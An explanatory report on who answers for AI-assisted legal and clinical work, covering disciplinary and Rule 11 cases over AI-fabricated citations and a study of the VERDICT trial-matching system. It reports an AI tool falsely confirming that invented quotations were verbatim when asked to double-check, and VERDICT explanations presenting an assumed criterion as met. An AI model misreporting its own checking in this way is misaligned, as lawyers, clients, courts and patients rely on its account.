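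A European attorney whose AI-drafted application contains a technical error therefore answers mainly to the client and the profession. The client may suffer more than the attorney, because the European Patent Office's strict rules on added matter may prevent a correction that goes beyond the original text.

### What the disciplinary cases cover

The best-known USPTO disciplinary cases of 2025 and 2026 concern citations that nobody had read. Anthony Matos, who had never practised trademark law, filed a brief with the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, the USPTO's tribunal for trademark disputes. The brief cited cases that did not exist and misquoted others. According to *The Citation Snafu*, Matos told the board he had found the cases through Google and had not read them. The board struck the brief, but his client still won on another ground.

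In March 2025 the USPTO publicly reprimanded Matos and required him to take courses on generative AI, under the settlement recorded in USPTO's *In the Matter of Anthony Matos*. The USPTO (2026) reports in training slides from January 2026 that a state bar also disciplined him. It is unclear whether he had used generative AI, but this matters little under 37 CFR 11.18, since he had to read the cases he cited wherever he found them.

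Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney in California, used AI to prepare a chart that he filed in a Pennsylvania federal court. The chart proposed meanings for ten claim terms in two patents on ammunition magazines. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the chart cited the patents' written descriptions 22 times and their prosecution histories, the records of their examination at the patent office, 26 times. Only two of the 48 citations were real. Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the documents, asked the AI to confirm that its quotations were verbatim, and asked it to double-check its work. The AI confirmed the quotations. He then gave the results to a second AI, which missed the errors and made things worse.

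Mitchell corrected the chart within a day, and the court declined to sanction him. National Law Review's *Hallucinated Help* reports that the USPTO still reprimanded him in July 2026, although he had never appeared before it. He accepted that he had broken its rules on competence, diligence, misrepresentation and the administration of justice. The case shows that the office may discipline registered practitioners for work they file elsewhere.

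Both cases involve failures of fidelity, which are comparatively easy to prove. Mitchell had the documents and could have searched them for each quotation. Neither case settles what would happen to an attorney who quoted the patent accurately but relied on an AI tool's mistaken reading of a term. The competence rule would presumably apply, and the office would have to show that a competent colleague would have questioned the reading, which is much harder than showing that a quotation does not exist.

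### What makes an opinion worth relying on

Companies often ask a patent attorney for a written opinion before they launch a product. For a freedom-to-operate opinion, the attorney searches for patents that might block the product and assesses each serious candidate. A non-infringement opinion usually concerns one patent the company already knows about. For both, the attorney must decide what the claims mean, compare them with the product, and consider whether a court might find infringement by equivalents.

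These opinions matter mostly for damages. They do not protect a company from liability, because a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists. US courts may increase a patent owner's damages up to threefold, but in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016) the Supreme Court reserved such increases for egregious conduct, typically deliberate infringement. The court also held that culpability depends on what the infringer knew when it acted. Previously, a company could often avoid increased damages by presenting a reasonable defence at trial, even if nobody had thought of it before the launch. An opinion from before the launch is now better evidence, because it helps show what the company believed at the time.

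A company does not have to obtain a legal opinion. Under 35 USC 298, a patent owner may not use the company's failure to get or present legal advice as proof of wilful infringement. If the company relies on an opinion in court, it generally gives up the confidentiality of its communications with counsel on the same subject. The patent owner may then see how the attorney used AI, including results that the opinion left out.

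Courts have judged opinions by their thoroughness and by the facts behind them. In *Ortho v. Smith* (1992), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, asked whether an opinion was thorough enough to make the client believe that a court might reasonably rule in the client's favour. To meet that test, the attorney should have read the patent and its prosecution history and given reasons for each conclusion. In *Comark v. Harris* (1998), the same court held that an opinion loses its value as evidence if the client deliberately withholds material information from the attorney. An opinion is therefore also a conditional output, because it depends on the facts the client supplied, and the client answers for those facts.

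### Could an AI analysis do the same job?

An AI analysis without an attorney's judgement is not advice of counsel, but it might still help to show good faith. The test in *Halo* depends on the infringer's state of mind, and the law does not require the infringer's belief to come from a lawyer. Justice Breyer wrote in a concurrence, joined by two other justices, that an engineer at a small firm might reasonably conclude without legal advice that a product does not infringe. If so, a court could presumably also consider the judgement of an engineer who had used an AI analysis.

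But the engineer must actually have made a judgement. Koomullil's memory module satisfied the claim under the broad reading but not the narrow one, and both results had valid certificates. A manager who saw only the narrow result would have no view about which reading a court would adopt. If the manager saw both and launched the product because the narrow result was convenient, he or she might be worse off than if the company had never run the analysis, since the report would show that the company knew of the patent and of a reading on which it might infringe.

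An AI analysis can have value even though it is conditional, because an attorney's opinion also depends on assumptions. But the attorney adds a reasoned prediction about the disputed reading, and the patent owner can question her about it. For a company that asked sensible questions and understood the answers, an AI analysis is probably better than no record. It is a poor substitute for an attorney's opinion when the result depends on a contested term, which is when the company most needs that opinion.

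An attorney also cannot solve the problem by signing the AI's report. IPWatchdog's *Verify, Don't Delegate* (2026) reports that a California statute taking effect in January 2027 forbids attorneys to delegate the practice of law to AI and requires them to take reasonable steps to verify its output. An attorney who adopted the report without forming her own view would risk violating the statute, and the company would have paid for an opinion that a court might not respect.

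### A hypothetical search that finds no blocking patent

Suppose a company plans to sell a bicycle light in the United States that brightens when the rider slows down. On 1 September 2026, its attorney uses an AI tool to search a commercial database of US patents. The tool compares the company's description of the light with every claim and reports "no blocking patent". A second program confirms that the tool processed the whole database and that at least one limitation in every claim scored below the threshold. The attorney advises the company to go ahead, and it launches the light in January 2027.

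If the light infringes a patent, the company is liable to the patent owner, whatever went wrong with the search. The table shows who might then be liable to the company.

| Input | What someone checked | What the advice assumed | Who might answer to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database coverage | The tool processed every patent in the database | The database was complete on 1 September | The attorney, if she did not check its date; the vendor, if it had promised current data |
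| Unpublished applications | Nothing | No secret application would become a blocking patent | Nobody, if the attorney explained the gap; otherwise the attorney |
| Reading of claim terms | Every claim failed under the tool's reading | A court would read the terms the same way | The attorney, if a competent colleague would have warned of another reading |
| Product description | The tool used the description it received | The light on sale matches the description | The company itself, if it supplied wrong facts or changed the design |

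Suppose the vendor had last updated the database on 30 June. The USPTO grants roughly 6,000 patents a week, so about 50,000 would be missing, including any granted on 14 July that covered the light. The second program could not detect the gap, because it compared the tool's work with the database and not with the patent office's records. The attorney would have little excuse for not searching the missing weeks separately, since she could have found the update date in a minute.

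Even a careful search would not find the unpublished applications. The USPTO normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so one first filed in November 2025 would stay secret until about May 2027. Some applicants who file only in the United States can keep theirs secret until grant. If a secret application became a patent, the company might have to pay for sales after the grant or redesign the light, but it could not have infringed wilfully before it knew of the patent. The attorney's duty is to explain this gap and suggest another search. A second search in March 2028 would find most of the applications that were secret at the time of the first search.

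Interpreting claim terms is harder because the blocking patent may already have been in the database. Suppose one claim requires "a brake sensor", and the tool takes this to mean a switch on the brake lever. The company's light has no such switch and detects slowing with an accelerometer. If a court decides that an accelerometer can be a brake sensor, the limitation is met and the light may infringe. The tool's reading is a pivotal condition, but the conclusion "no blocking patent" omits it.

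A competent attorney would probably have asked for the closest patents and read their claims herself. If she had considered both readings and reasonably preferred the narrow one, a court's later disagreement would not make her negligent. If she had explained both readings to the company and it had launched anyway, the company would have accepted the risk. Without an attorney, the company would have taken the same risk unknowingly, and its only recourse would have been its contract with the vendor.

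It would be a mistake for the company to ask for a report with only the reassuring sentence and no list of close patents. A cautious manager might prefer such a report, because once the company has read the list, the patent owner can more easily prove that it knew of the patent. But US courts can treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, and without the list the company would lose its best chance to replace the accelerometer before the launch.

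## Who answers for AI-assisted court filings?

Every lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court answers for the law and the facts in it, whether a colleague, a client or a chatbot supplied them. Courts have applied this rule strictly to invented cases, which a lawyer can usually detect in minutes. They have been more forgiving of briefs that rest on a mistaken assumption if a competent lawyer could have made the same mistake, though the client may still lose the case because of the error.

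### What a signature promises the court

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 governs most papers filed in federal civil cases, and the patent office's signature rule, 37 CFR 11.18, closely follows it. A lawyer who signs a court paper therefore makes much the same promises as a patent practitioner about her inquiry, legal arguments and factual claims. She also certifies that the paper has no improper purpose, such as delay, and that its denials of the other side's claims are reasonable.

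The test is objective, so a lawyer can break the rule while honestly believing every word she files. What counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. In 1983 the committee that drafts the rule listed several, including how much time the lawyer had, whether she had to rely on her client for the facts, and whether she depended on another lawyer. She may therefore use other people's work, but the Supreme Court held in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel* (1989) that a signer cannot leave it to a partner or subordinate to decide that a paper is sound. This makes the duty non-delegable in a stricter sense than a hospital's, because a signing lawyer has to do some of the checking herself, whereas a hospital can have a contractor do all the work as long as the hospital answers for the result.

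The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. The opinion does not bind courts or state regulators, though many follow the model rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read every remaining contract. For court papers, lawyers must check the citations and the analysis, and correct errors such as the omission of a controlling case.

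Checking only a sample of the citations in a brief would not work well. Suppose a tool gets each citation right 98% of the time and its errors are independent. A brief with 40 citations then has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false citation. A lawyer who checked a few and found them correct would learn little about the rest, and one invented case is enough for a violation.

### Facts that a lawyer may plead before proving them

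Rule 11(b)(3) allows a lawyer to make a factual claim that she cannot yet support if she specifically identifies it as such and it "will likely have evidentiary support" after further investigation or discovery. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents. Suppose a company suspects that a competitor's sealed chip contains the company's patented circuit. The company has measured how the chip behaves but cannot see inside it. Its lawyer may write that "on information and belief" the chip contains the circuit, and that she expects the competitor's design files to confirm this.

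The rule lets lawyers make a labelled assumption, so the opponent and the judge can see which claim remains unproved and what kind of evidence should settle it. According to the drafting committee's notes from 1993, a party that has had a fair chance to find the evidence and has not found it must stop pressing the claim. Koomullil's patent certificates have no equivalent. A match score of 0.58 enters the calculation in the same way whether an engineer has confirmed it or nobody has looked at it.

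A lawyer who labels a claim must still investigate it before she files. If she has an AI tool's output that the chip probably contains the circuit, but no measurements, datasheet or other reason to believe it, she cannot honestly predict that evidence will turn up. She does not yet have to prove that the chip contains the circuit, but she must be able to defend her prediction.

The rule makes no similar allowance for law, so a lawyer cannot cite a precedent and mark it as one she hopes to find. The difference is sensible, because the opponent may hold the only evidence of what is inside a chip, while anyone with access to a law library or database can look up a case before filing. If the meaning of a legal term is in dispute, the lawyer can still state her assumption and argue in the alternative, showing what follows under each reading.

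### Five names on one brief

Lexos Media owns patents on changing the image of a computer cursor. It sued the online retailer Overstock over a feature that shows an enlarged view of a product when a shopper moves the cursor over its picture. The two sides had agreed that a "cursor image" had to be a movable image that the user can control and had to show where on the screen the user can enter something. Lexos's technical expert, Samuel Russ, left out the second part of that definition. In June 2025 Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony and to decide the case in its favour without a trial.

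Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, drafted Lexos's brief defending the expert. He used ChatGPT twice to find cases. In his sworn *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026), he recalled describing the facts and telling it that his expert had used "an incomplete construction" of the term. For the second search, he asked it to act as a judge and write an order denying Overstock's motion. He did not check any of the results or tell his colleagues. Lexos filed the brief on 7 July 2025 under the names of five lawyers.

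Overstock's lawyers found the false citations and listed them in a table. Lexos then asked to file a corrected version with some new authority and argument, but Judge Julie Robinson refused. She let Lexos refile the brief only with the defective material removed, which left three case citations. She also ordered all five of Lexos's lawyers to explain themselves under penalty of perjury.

In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas publicly admonished five lawyers for violating Rule 11 in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026). Judge Robinson set further penalties according to each lawyer's fault.

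| Lawyer | Part in the brief | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Sandeep Seth, co-counsel | Drafted it with ChatGPT and did not check the citations | $5,000 fine; loss of permission to appear in the Kansas court; must report himself to state disciplinary authorities and file his firm's checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead attorney and head of his firm | Did not read it | $3,000 fine; must file his firm's checking procedures |
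| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel at Joe's firm | Did not read it | $3,000 fine |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read it on the day it was due but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Michael Doell, associate at Joe's firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |

Joe and Kula argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect Seth of using it. But the ban did not apply to Seth, who worked elsewhere, and Joe gave no information about how the firm enforced it. Robinson pointed out that neither man had to sign. She also gave weight to the fact that neither accepted responsibility for signing.

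Cooper had at least read the brief, and nothing in it looked suspicious to him. He admitted he should have checked the citations and volunteered not to sponsor lawyers from outside Kansas for a year, and his firm adopted a new policy. Doell had also broken the rule, but Robinson thought his superiors had put him in an "untenable position". They had given him a much more experienced lawyer's draft to tidy and had not expected him to question its law.

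Everyone who signed therefore had the same duty, but the penalty depended on what each person did, how much authority they had, and how they responded afterwards. This is reasonable for junior lawyers, but it slightly weakens the deterrent, because a firm could put an associate's name on a brief knowing that the court would probably blame someone else.

Seth promised never to use AI to find case law again. Robinson found the promise insufficient because the violation was using a tool Seth did not understand and failing to check what it gave him, not using AI itself. A lawyer who gave up AI could still file unchecked research from a colleague.

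All five lawyers stressed that they had not meant to mislead anyone, which did not help them in Kansas but might have elsewhere. Robinson acknowledged in the order that the federal appeals court for New York requires a finding of bad faith when a judge raises Rule 11 without a request from the other side and the lawyer can no longer withdraw the paper. Under that standard, Joe and Kula might have avoided the fines, since nobody suggested that they knew about the false citations.

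### Four steps in checking a citation

A lawyer who cites a case needs to know that it exists, that it says what the brief claims, that it is still good law, and that it fits the facts. Software can do much more to settle the first three questions than the last.

| Step | What software can settle | What a lawyer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | Whether the name, number, court and date match an entry in a legal database | Very little, unless the database is incomplete |
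| It says what the brief claims | Whether the quoted words appear in the opinion | Whether the opinion supports a paraphrase, and whether the words state the court's ruling or only one side's argument |
| It is still good law | Whether a later court has expressly reversed or overruled it | Whether a later decision has weakened it without naming it, or has rejected only a different part |
| It fits the facts | Which other cases look similar | Whether the differences matter |

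The Kansas brief failed in almost all of these ways. It cited *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, which does not exist. The case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had decided herself, so a search for the number would have exposed the problem at once. The brief also attributed invented quotations to several real cases, which a text search of each opinion would have revealed.

Other errors could be caught only by reading the cited case. The brief cited *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan* to show that courts may admit an expert's opinion that rests on a partly wrong definition of a claim term. The case is real, but it supported the other side. The Federal Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert's evidence because that evidence rested on a wrong definition. Software could have confirmed the case's name, volume and page number without detecting the error.

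The brief's use of *i4i v. Microsoft* was more accurate. The Federal Circuit did hold in that case that the opponent should challenge certain expert evidence through cross-examination rather than seek to exclude it. But those challenges concerned a damages calculation and a survey, and neither expert had used an incomplete definition of a claim term. Because the case exists and contains a relevant principle, only someone who compared its facts with those of the case being briefed would have noticed that it did not support the brief's argument.

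None of the eleven problems on Robinson's list involves an overruled case. Lawyers check for overruled cases with citators, commercial services that record how later courts have treated a decision. A citator's reliability depends on when it was last updated and how its editors classified the later cases. It also cannot determine how much a new decision on a related question should concern a lawyer.

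Lawyers should look up citations in a legal database. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon recommended a reliable citation-checking service as the obvious solution. Asking another chatbot is a poor substitute. The patent attorney Brian Mitchell found that his second AI had missed the errors in his claim chart.

The first two steps mostly check a conditional output's fidelity to a source, and comparing the facts checks its fitness. The Kansas lawyers failed on both, but courts have punished failures of fidelity much more readily. The wording of one appellate warning suggests that this is because lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case stands for, but not about whether it exists. In *Picon-Diaz v. Bondi*, an immigration case from February 2026, the Tenth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Kansas, Colorado and four other states,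 warned a lawyer about an apparently invented case but did not sanction him. As quoted in Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026), the court told lawyers to cite real cases that contain the quotations attributed to them and "arguably stand for the propositions for which they are cited".

### Other decisions from 2026

The Tenth Circuit also applied the duty to a lawyer acting for herself. Kusmin Amarsingh sued Frontier Airlines, lost, and appealed. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that she admitted using ChatGPT, which had invented seven of her citations. She had not intended to mislead the court, but courts judge conduct objectively under the appellate rule on frivolous appeals, as they do under Rule 11 in Kansas. The court called her failure to check the citations "reckless", ordered her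 to pay Frontier $1,000, and sent its order to the attorney regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed (Colorado Politics, *10th Circuit orders lawyer to pay $1,000 for faulty AI citations*, 2026).

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Tennessee and three other states, went further in *Whiting v. City of Athens* in March 2026. After finding more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations in the briefs, the court fined lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and double costs. It did not find that they had used AI. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports the court's position that no filing should contain a citation, however generated, that a lawyer has not personally read and verified.

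In *Whiting*, the court also asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used generative AI, and how they had checked the citations. According to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the protection for lawyers' working papers prevented it from asking. A lawyer who keeps a short record of who read each case, and when, can answer such questions easily. Without one, she has to rely on memory, as Seth did when he told Robinson that he might have believed he had already checked.

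Admitting an error promptly usually helps, but repeating it can lose the client's case. In a New York trademark case, the lawyer Steven Feldman repeatedly filed papers with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotations. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla concluded she had to enter default judgment against his client, Affable Avenue LLC. The client lost because of citations that its lawyer should have checked. It may be able to sue him for negligence, but only if it can show that his conduct harmed it, which is difficult for a client that would probably have lost anyway.

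Opponents and judges do not always catch what the signer missed, so a signer would be unwise to treat the other side's silence as confirmation that a filing is accurate. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief full of invented quotations, but it awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fabrications. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeals court set aside a trial court's order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order, and the trial judge had signed it.

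Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, maintains an online database of cases involving citations invented by AI. It contained 509 cases in November 2025, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Robinson's order. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has since written that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The database includes only cases that somebody noticed, so it understates the number of false citations. It is even less useful for estimating how often lawyers rely on accurate citations and wrong assumptions, because nobody can find a wrong assumption by looking up a case number.

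### The English approach

English law reaches much the same result without a rule like Rule 11. In June 2025 the High Court decided two matters together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim against a London council. In the other, a banking dispute, 18 of the 45 cases cited in a solicitor's filing did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools.

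The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources before using them. A US lawyer may sometimes rely on her client for facts, but neither system would allow a lawyer to rely on the client for law. The court considered that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to begin them. It also told the heads of barristers' chambers and the managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and warned that future hearings would examine whether they had. Robinson's order to Joe about his firm's procedures has a similar purpose.

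England also has a counterpart to the labelled factual claim. A witness statement must show which facts the witness knows personally and which are matters of information or belief, and must give the source of the latter. This is stricter than the American practice of pleading "on information and belief" in a complaint, because the other side gets a named source to investigate.

### Accurate citations and a wrong assumption

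The fake-citation cases show little about who answers for conditional outputs, because Seth, Amarsingh and Feldman filed material that nobody had checked. A lawyer who confirms every citation but begins from a wrong assumption has behaved quite differently, and she cannot predict how a court would treat her from a penalty for inventing *Hockett v. City of Topeka*. The rest of the Kansas lawsuit gives some guidance on her situation.

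Russ's report was a conditional output. His comparison of the patents with Overstock's website might have been faultless if a cursor image were any movable image that a user can control. The report stated this definition in a table of the definitions that the court had adopted and the parties had accepted. The definition came from an earlier Lexos lawsuit against Amazon. Less than three months later, in a case against Nike, the same federal court in Texas had added the words missing from it, to distinguish cursor images from other things a user can move on a screen, such as scroll bars.

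In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas excluded his testimony. Lexos had argued that the omission was a clerical error and made no difference, since a cursor image always indicates where a user can enter something. Robinson replied that the missing words were material and that it didn't matter whether the mistake was accidental. She followed a distinction the Federal Circuit drew in *Barry v. DePuy Synthes* earlier in 2026: the jury decides how much to believe an expert who applies the court's definition unconvincingly, but the judge must exclude an opinion that actually contradicts the definition.

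Under this distinction, a certificate for a proof-checked patent analysis would face exclusion if it applied the wrong definition of "rank translation", even if its arithmetic were sound. If the definition were right but the match score doubtful, the certificate might still reach the jury, provided the scoring method met the ordinary standards for expert evidence.

Overstock warned Lexos about Russ's mistake in February 2025 and later asked for sanctions, but Robinson found no violation of Rule 11. She did criticise Lexos for waiting until April to offer a correction, and found that its habit of repairing expert reports after the deadline showed bad faith. Overstock won the whole case the same month because Lexos's infringement theory did not fit the agreed definition, according to *Overstock Slips Cursor IP Suit After Claim Construction Issue* (Weld, 2026).

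The four fined lawyers owed $12,000 between them for the false citations. By the end of March, Lexos itself had been ordered to pay $81,132 for Overstock's costs in responding to a late expert report, and Overstock was seeking another $2.8 million in legal fees. Bloomberg Law's *Web Cursor Patent Owner Says It Can’t Pay Overstock’s Legal Fees* (2026) reports that Lexos said it could not afford even the $81,132.

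A wrong assumption can still bring sanctions if no reasonable lawyer would have made it. In *Raylon v. Complus* (2012), a patent required a display "pivotally mounted" on a handheld device. The owner sued companies whose displays did not pivot, arguing that a user could tilt the whole device. The Federal Circuit held that this reading violated Rule 11. When the case returned to the trial court, the court ordered the owner's lawyers to give up about $300,000 in proceeds from earlier settlements and added a 50% penalty, as Akin Gump's *Court Issues Rule 11 Sanctions Against Plaintiff’s Counsel* (2015) reports. Checking the lawyers' citations would not have prevented the sanctions, because they had cited real law and applied it to real products.

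Rule 11 therefore covers assumptions as well as citations, but a false assumption doesn't violate the rule if the lawyer had reasonable grounds for it. A lawyer who adopts an AI tool's interpretation of a disputed term is probably safe from sanctions if she has read the patent and can make a serious argument for that interpretation. She is at greater risk of sanctions if she never noticed that the tool had chosen an interpretation.

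Seth's second request to ChatGPT contained such a choice. He asked for cases about an expert criticised for "inadvertently using an immaterial incomplete claim construction". This assumed the omission was immaterial, which was the main point in dispute. If ChatGPT had returned real cases, accurately quoted and still good law, in which courts had forgiven immaterial mistakes, every citation would have passed a database check and the five lawyers would probably have avoided the fines. Russ's testimony would still have been excluded, because Robinson found the omission material.

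If Lexos sued its lawyers for negligence over the expert report, the false citations would matter less than the lawyers' earlier failure to check the report against the agreed definition. That definition was one sentence long, and Russ had copied half of it into his report in December 2024. A competent patent lawyer would probably have compared the two before serving the report on Overstock, and could have seen the difference without an AI tool.

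## What does a checked clinical eligibility decision assume about the patient?

A checked eligibility decision assumes that the patient's record is accurate and that the facts missing from it would not have changed the answer. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a September 2026 paper by researchers at Stanford and three other institutions, describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials and makes some of these assumptions visible. A language model translates a trial's entry criteria and a patient's record into logic, and a separate program, the solver, derives the decision. In a test on 363 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer 59 times. The researchers traced 31 of these disagreements to how VERDICT had filled in missing information, and none to the solver's logic.

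### From a record to a decision

A trial has inclusion criteria, which patients must meet, and exclusion criteria, which rule patients out. VERDICT's language model breaks both into the smallest requirements that can be checked separately, such as a minimum age or a past diagnosis, and links each one to the sentence it came from. It then searches the patient's record only for those facts.

Each value gets one of three labels. It is *observed* if the record supplies it. If the record does not, VERDICT uses a written policy on missing information. Such a policy might be to presume that a patient does not have a disease the record never mentions. A value that comes from the policy is *imputed*. If the policy doesn't cover the value either, it is *unresolved*.

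The solver checks whether a set of logical and numerical requirements can all be true together. It must keep the observed and imputed values, but it can give an unresolved item any value that would help the patient qualify. VERDICT returns "eligible" if some combination of values meets all the trial's requirements, and "ineligible" otherwise. "Eligible" therefore means only that the observed and imputed values don't rule the patient out.

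Along with its decision, VERDICT reports the values that the solver assumed for unresolved items. It also reports the smallest possible set of pivotal conditions, which the solver finds by reversing the decision while changing as few of the patient's values as possible.

As in Koomullil's patent system, the guarantee covers only the steps after a language model has supplied the inputs. VERDICT adapts its method of writing trial criteria as logic from *SatIR* (2026), a search tool for clinical trials. *SatIR* uses a language model for the final match because nuanced clinical judgements and loosely defined patient groups are hard to express fully in logic. VERDICT uses the solver for that step, so anything the translation omits cannot affect the decision. For instance, VERDICT does not search the record for requirements mainly about how strong the evidence for a diagnosis must be.

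### One documented fact and one missing fact

Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18 and to score at least 60 on a standard blood test of kidney function. The record gives the patient's age as 54 but contains no kidney test. The decision then depends on the policy for missing tests.

| Policy for a missing test | Age | Kidney function | Decision | What the decision assumes | Pivotal condition |
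|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Observed: 54 | Unresolved | Eligible | Kidney function is at least 60 | Kidney function below 60 |
| Presume a normal result | Observed: 54 | Imputed: at least 60 | Eligible | The presumed result is right | Kidney function below 60 |
| Presume the patient fails | Observed: 54 | Imputed: below 60 | Ineligible | The presumed result is right | Kidney function of at least 60 |

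The logic is correct in every row, and the patient's kidney function is the same in all of them. A blood test result of 45 would make the first two decisions wrong, and a result of 75 would make the third wrong.

In the first two rows, an age below 18 would also reverse the decision. VERDICT counts that as one change, just like a change in kidney function, so its definition would allow the solver to name a 54-year-old's age as the pivotal condition. That answer would be true but useless, and a better search would prioritize values that are in doubt. The problem is smaller in practice because VERDICT's written explanations list assumptions for eligible patients and pivotal conditions for ineligible ones.

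VERDICT also uses the word "assumption" more narrowly than a reviewer should. It would list the presumed normal result in the second row as an imputed value, not an assumption, although nobody has tested the patient's kidneys in that case either. An observed value may also be wrong, like the 85 kg in the invented example of a dosing error.

Some listed assumptions, however, cannot affect the decision. If a trial accepts patients with either diabetes or high blood pressure and the record confirms diabetes, the list may still include an assumed blood pressure value. A reviewer who works through the list in order could waste time checking that value.

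### Eligible on age alone

In one of the researchers' examples, a 65-year-old man has sudden breathlessness and chest pain after a hip replacement. The trial accepts patients with an intermediate-risk pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). VERDICT marked him eligible because he was over 18. It left 12 items for staff to confirm in person, including whether a scan had shown a clot.

ZSPM, a matcher that relies on a language model throughout, rejected the same man because his record contained no scan and no results for several blood tests. The two systems handled these gaps differently. VERDICT's answer matched the reference answer and is useful to a coordinator deciding whom to call in for tests, but treating it as permission to enrol him would be dangerous.

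A language model writes VERDICT's explanations from the solver's output, and the wording can hide missing information that the logic records. In another example, a trial on sleep apnoea requires a stable medical history with no change in medicines that affect sleepiness. VERDICT's explanation lists this criterion as met for a 10-year-old boy, though three other systems found nothing about it in his record. Further down, the explanation includes a request for staff to confirm whether his medicines have changed. A coordinator who read only the first part would think the boy's record showed that he met the criterion, when VERDICT had only assumed it.

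### Where the 59 disagreements came from

The 363 pairs came from a clinical trial search task run by TREC (2021), a long-running series of evaluations for search tools. People with medical training wrote the patient descriptions, and physicians judged which trials suited each patient. Using GPT-5-mini as its language model, VERDICT scored 0.828 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of "eligible" answers that were right with the share of eligible patients the system found.

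The best matcher without a solver scored 0.776. DLSC, another system that combines a language model with a solver, scored only 0.700, so adding a solver does not guarantee better decisions. The researchers attribute VERDICT's advantage partly to its explicit treatment of missing information. They then reviewed VERDICT's 59 disagreements by hand.

| Source of the disagreement | Number | What might have settled it |
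|---|---|---|
| Missing information, filled in differently from the reference | 31 | The missing fact, or an agreed policy |
| Reference labels broader than strict eligibility | 14 | Labels made for eligibility decisions |
| Misread text | 10 | Comparing the logic with the original wording |
| Criteria that a patient record cannot settle | 3 | Asking the patient or the trial staff |
| A trial description without its inclusion criteria | 1 | The full description |

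A second proof of the solver's work would not have resolved any of these. A reviewer with ten minutes for a case should therefore start with the imputed and unresolved values, then compare the translated criteria with the original text. The reviewer can check the solver's reasoning last.

The 31 cases may not be mistakes about patients. The reference answers do not come with a policy on missing information, so VERDICT could disagree with them just by making another reasonable choice. The test also cannot show how often an assumption is true, because the patients are invented and missing facts, such as kidney function, cannot be checked. If VERDICT and a physician both assumed that a patient had no bleeding disorder, the case counted as a success.

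Misreading may also be more common than the figure of 10 suggests. The researchers had another language model compare 348 translated criteria with the originals under a lenient standard, and it rated 328 (94.3%) fully correct. The typical trial in the test had nine criteria, so if errors were independent, the chance of translating all nine correctly would be about 59%. Most errors did not change a decision, presumably because they concerned criteria that did not matter for that patient. The researchers also found that in at least four of 40 trials, the translation had lost part of a numerical range. For example, "aged 18 to 65" became "at least 18", which a 70-year-old could pass. They did not count these losses among the criterion errors.

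### Which patients the test left out

TREC planned for its assessors to sort each patient's trials into three groups: eligible, excluded and not relevant. "Excluded" meant that the patient met the inclusion criteria but an exclusion criterion applied. "Not relevant" covered trials for which the patient's description lacked the information needed to qualify. VERDICT's developers dropped the "not relevant" group, which they described as trials unrelated to the patient.

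They may therefore have removed the cases in which missing information mattered most. The invented 54-year-old with no kidney test could have been one of them. If the assessors followed the plan, they had judged that every remaining patient met the inclusion criteria, and the main question was whether an exclusion applied. The score of 0.828 also covers only pairs whose trials VERDICT had already translated into logic, which were 363 of the 1,000 in the original sample.

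A second test used 552 pairs, with reference labels from five GPT-5 judges given differently worded instructions. A clinician reviewed 32 pairs, chosen to include many difficult ones, and at first disagreed with the judges on 15. After reading the judges' reasoning, the clinician changed four verdicts, kept one, and considered both answers defensible in the other ten. Those ten disagreements were mostly about whether a missing fact should make a patient ineligible or be listed for follow-up at the first visit. The clinician described one such gap as "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit".

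### Following a missing-data policy

If experts can reasonably disagree about how to treat gaps in a patient's record, a hospital needs a policy that its software applies in the same way to every patient. The researchers tested whether two matchers without a solver, ZSPM and their own LLMMATCH, could follow such a policy. Without the policy in their instructions, the matchers reached the decision it required in 63 to 70% of cases. Adding it made little difference (65 to 68%). Even when software had selected the right rule for each missing item and filled in the value, the matchers reached the required decision in only 71 to 81% of cases.

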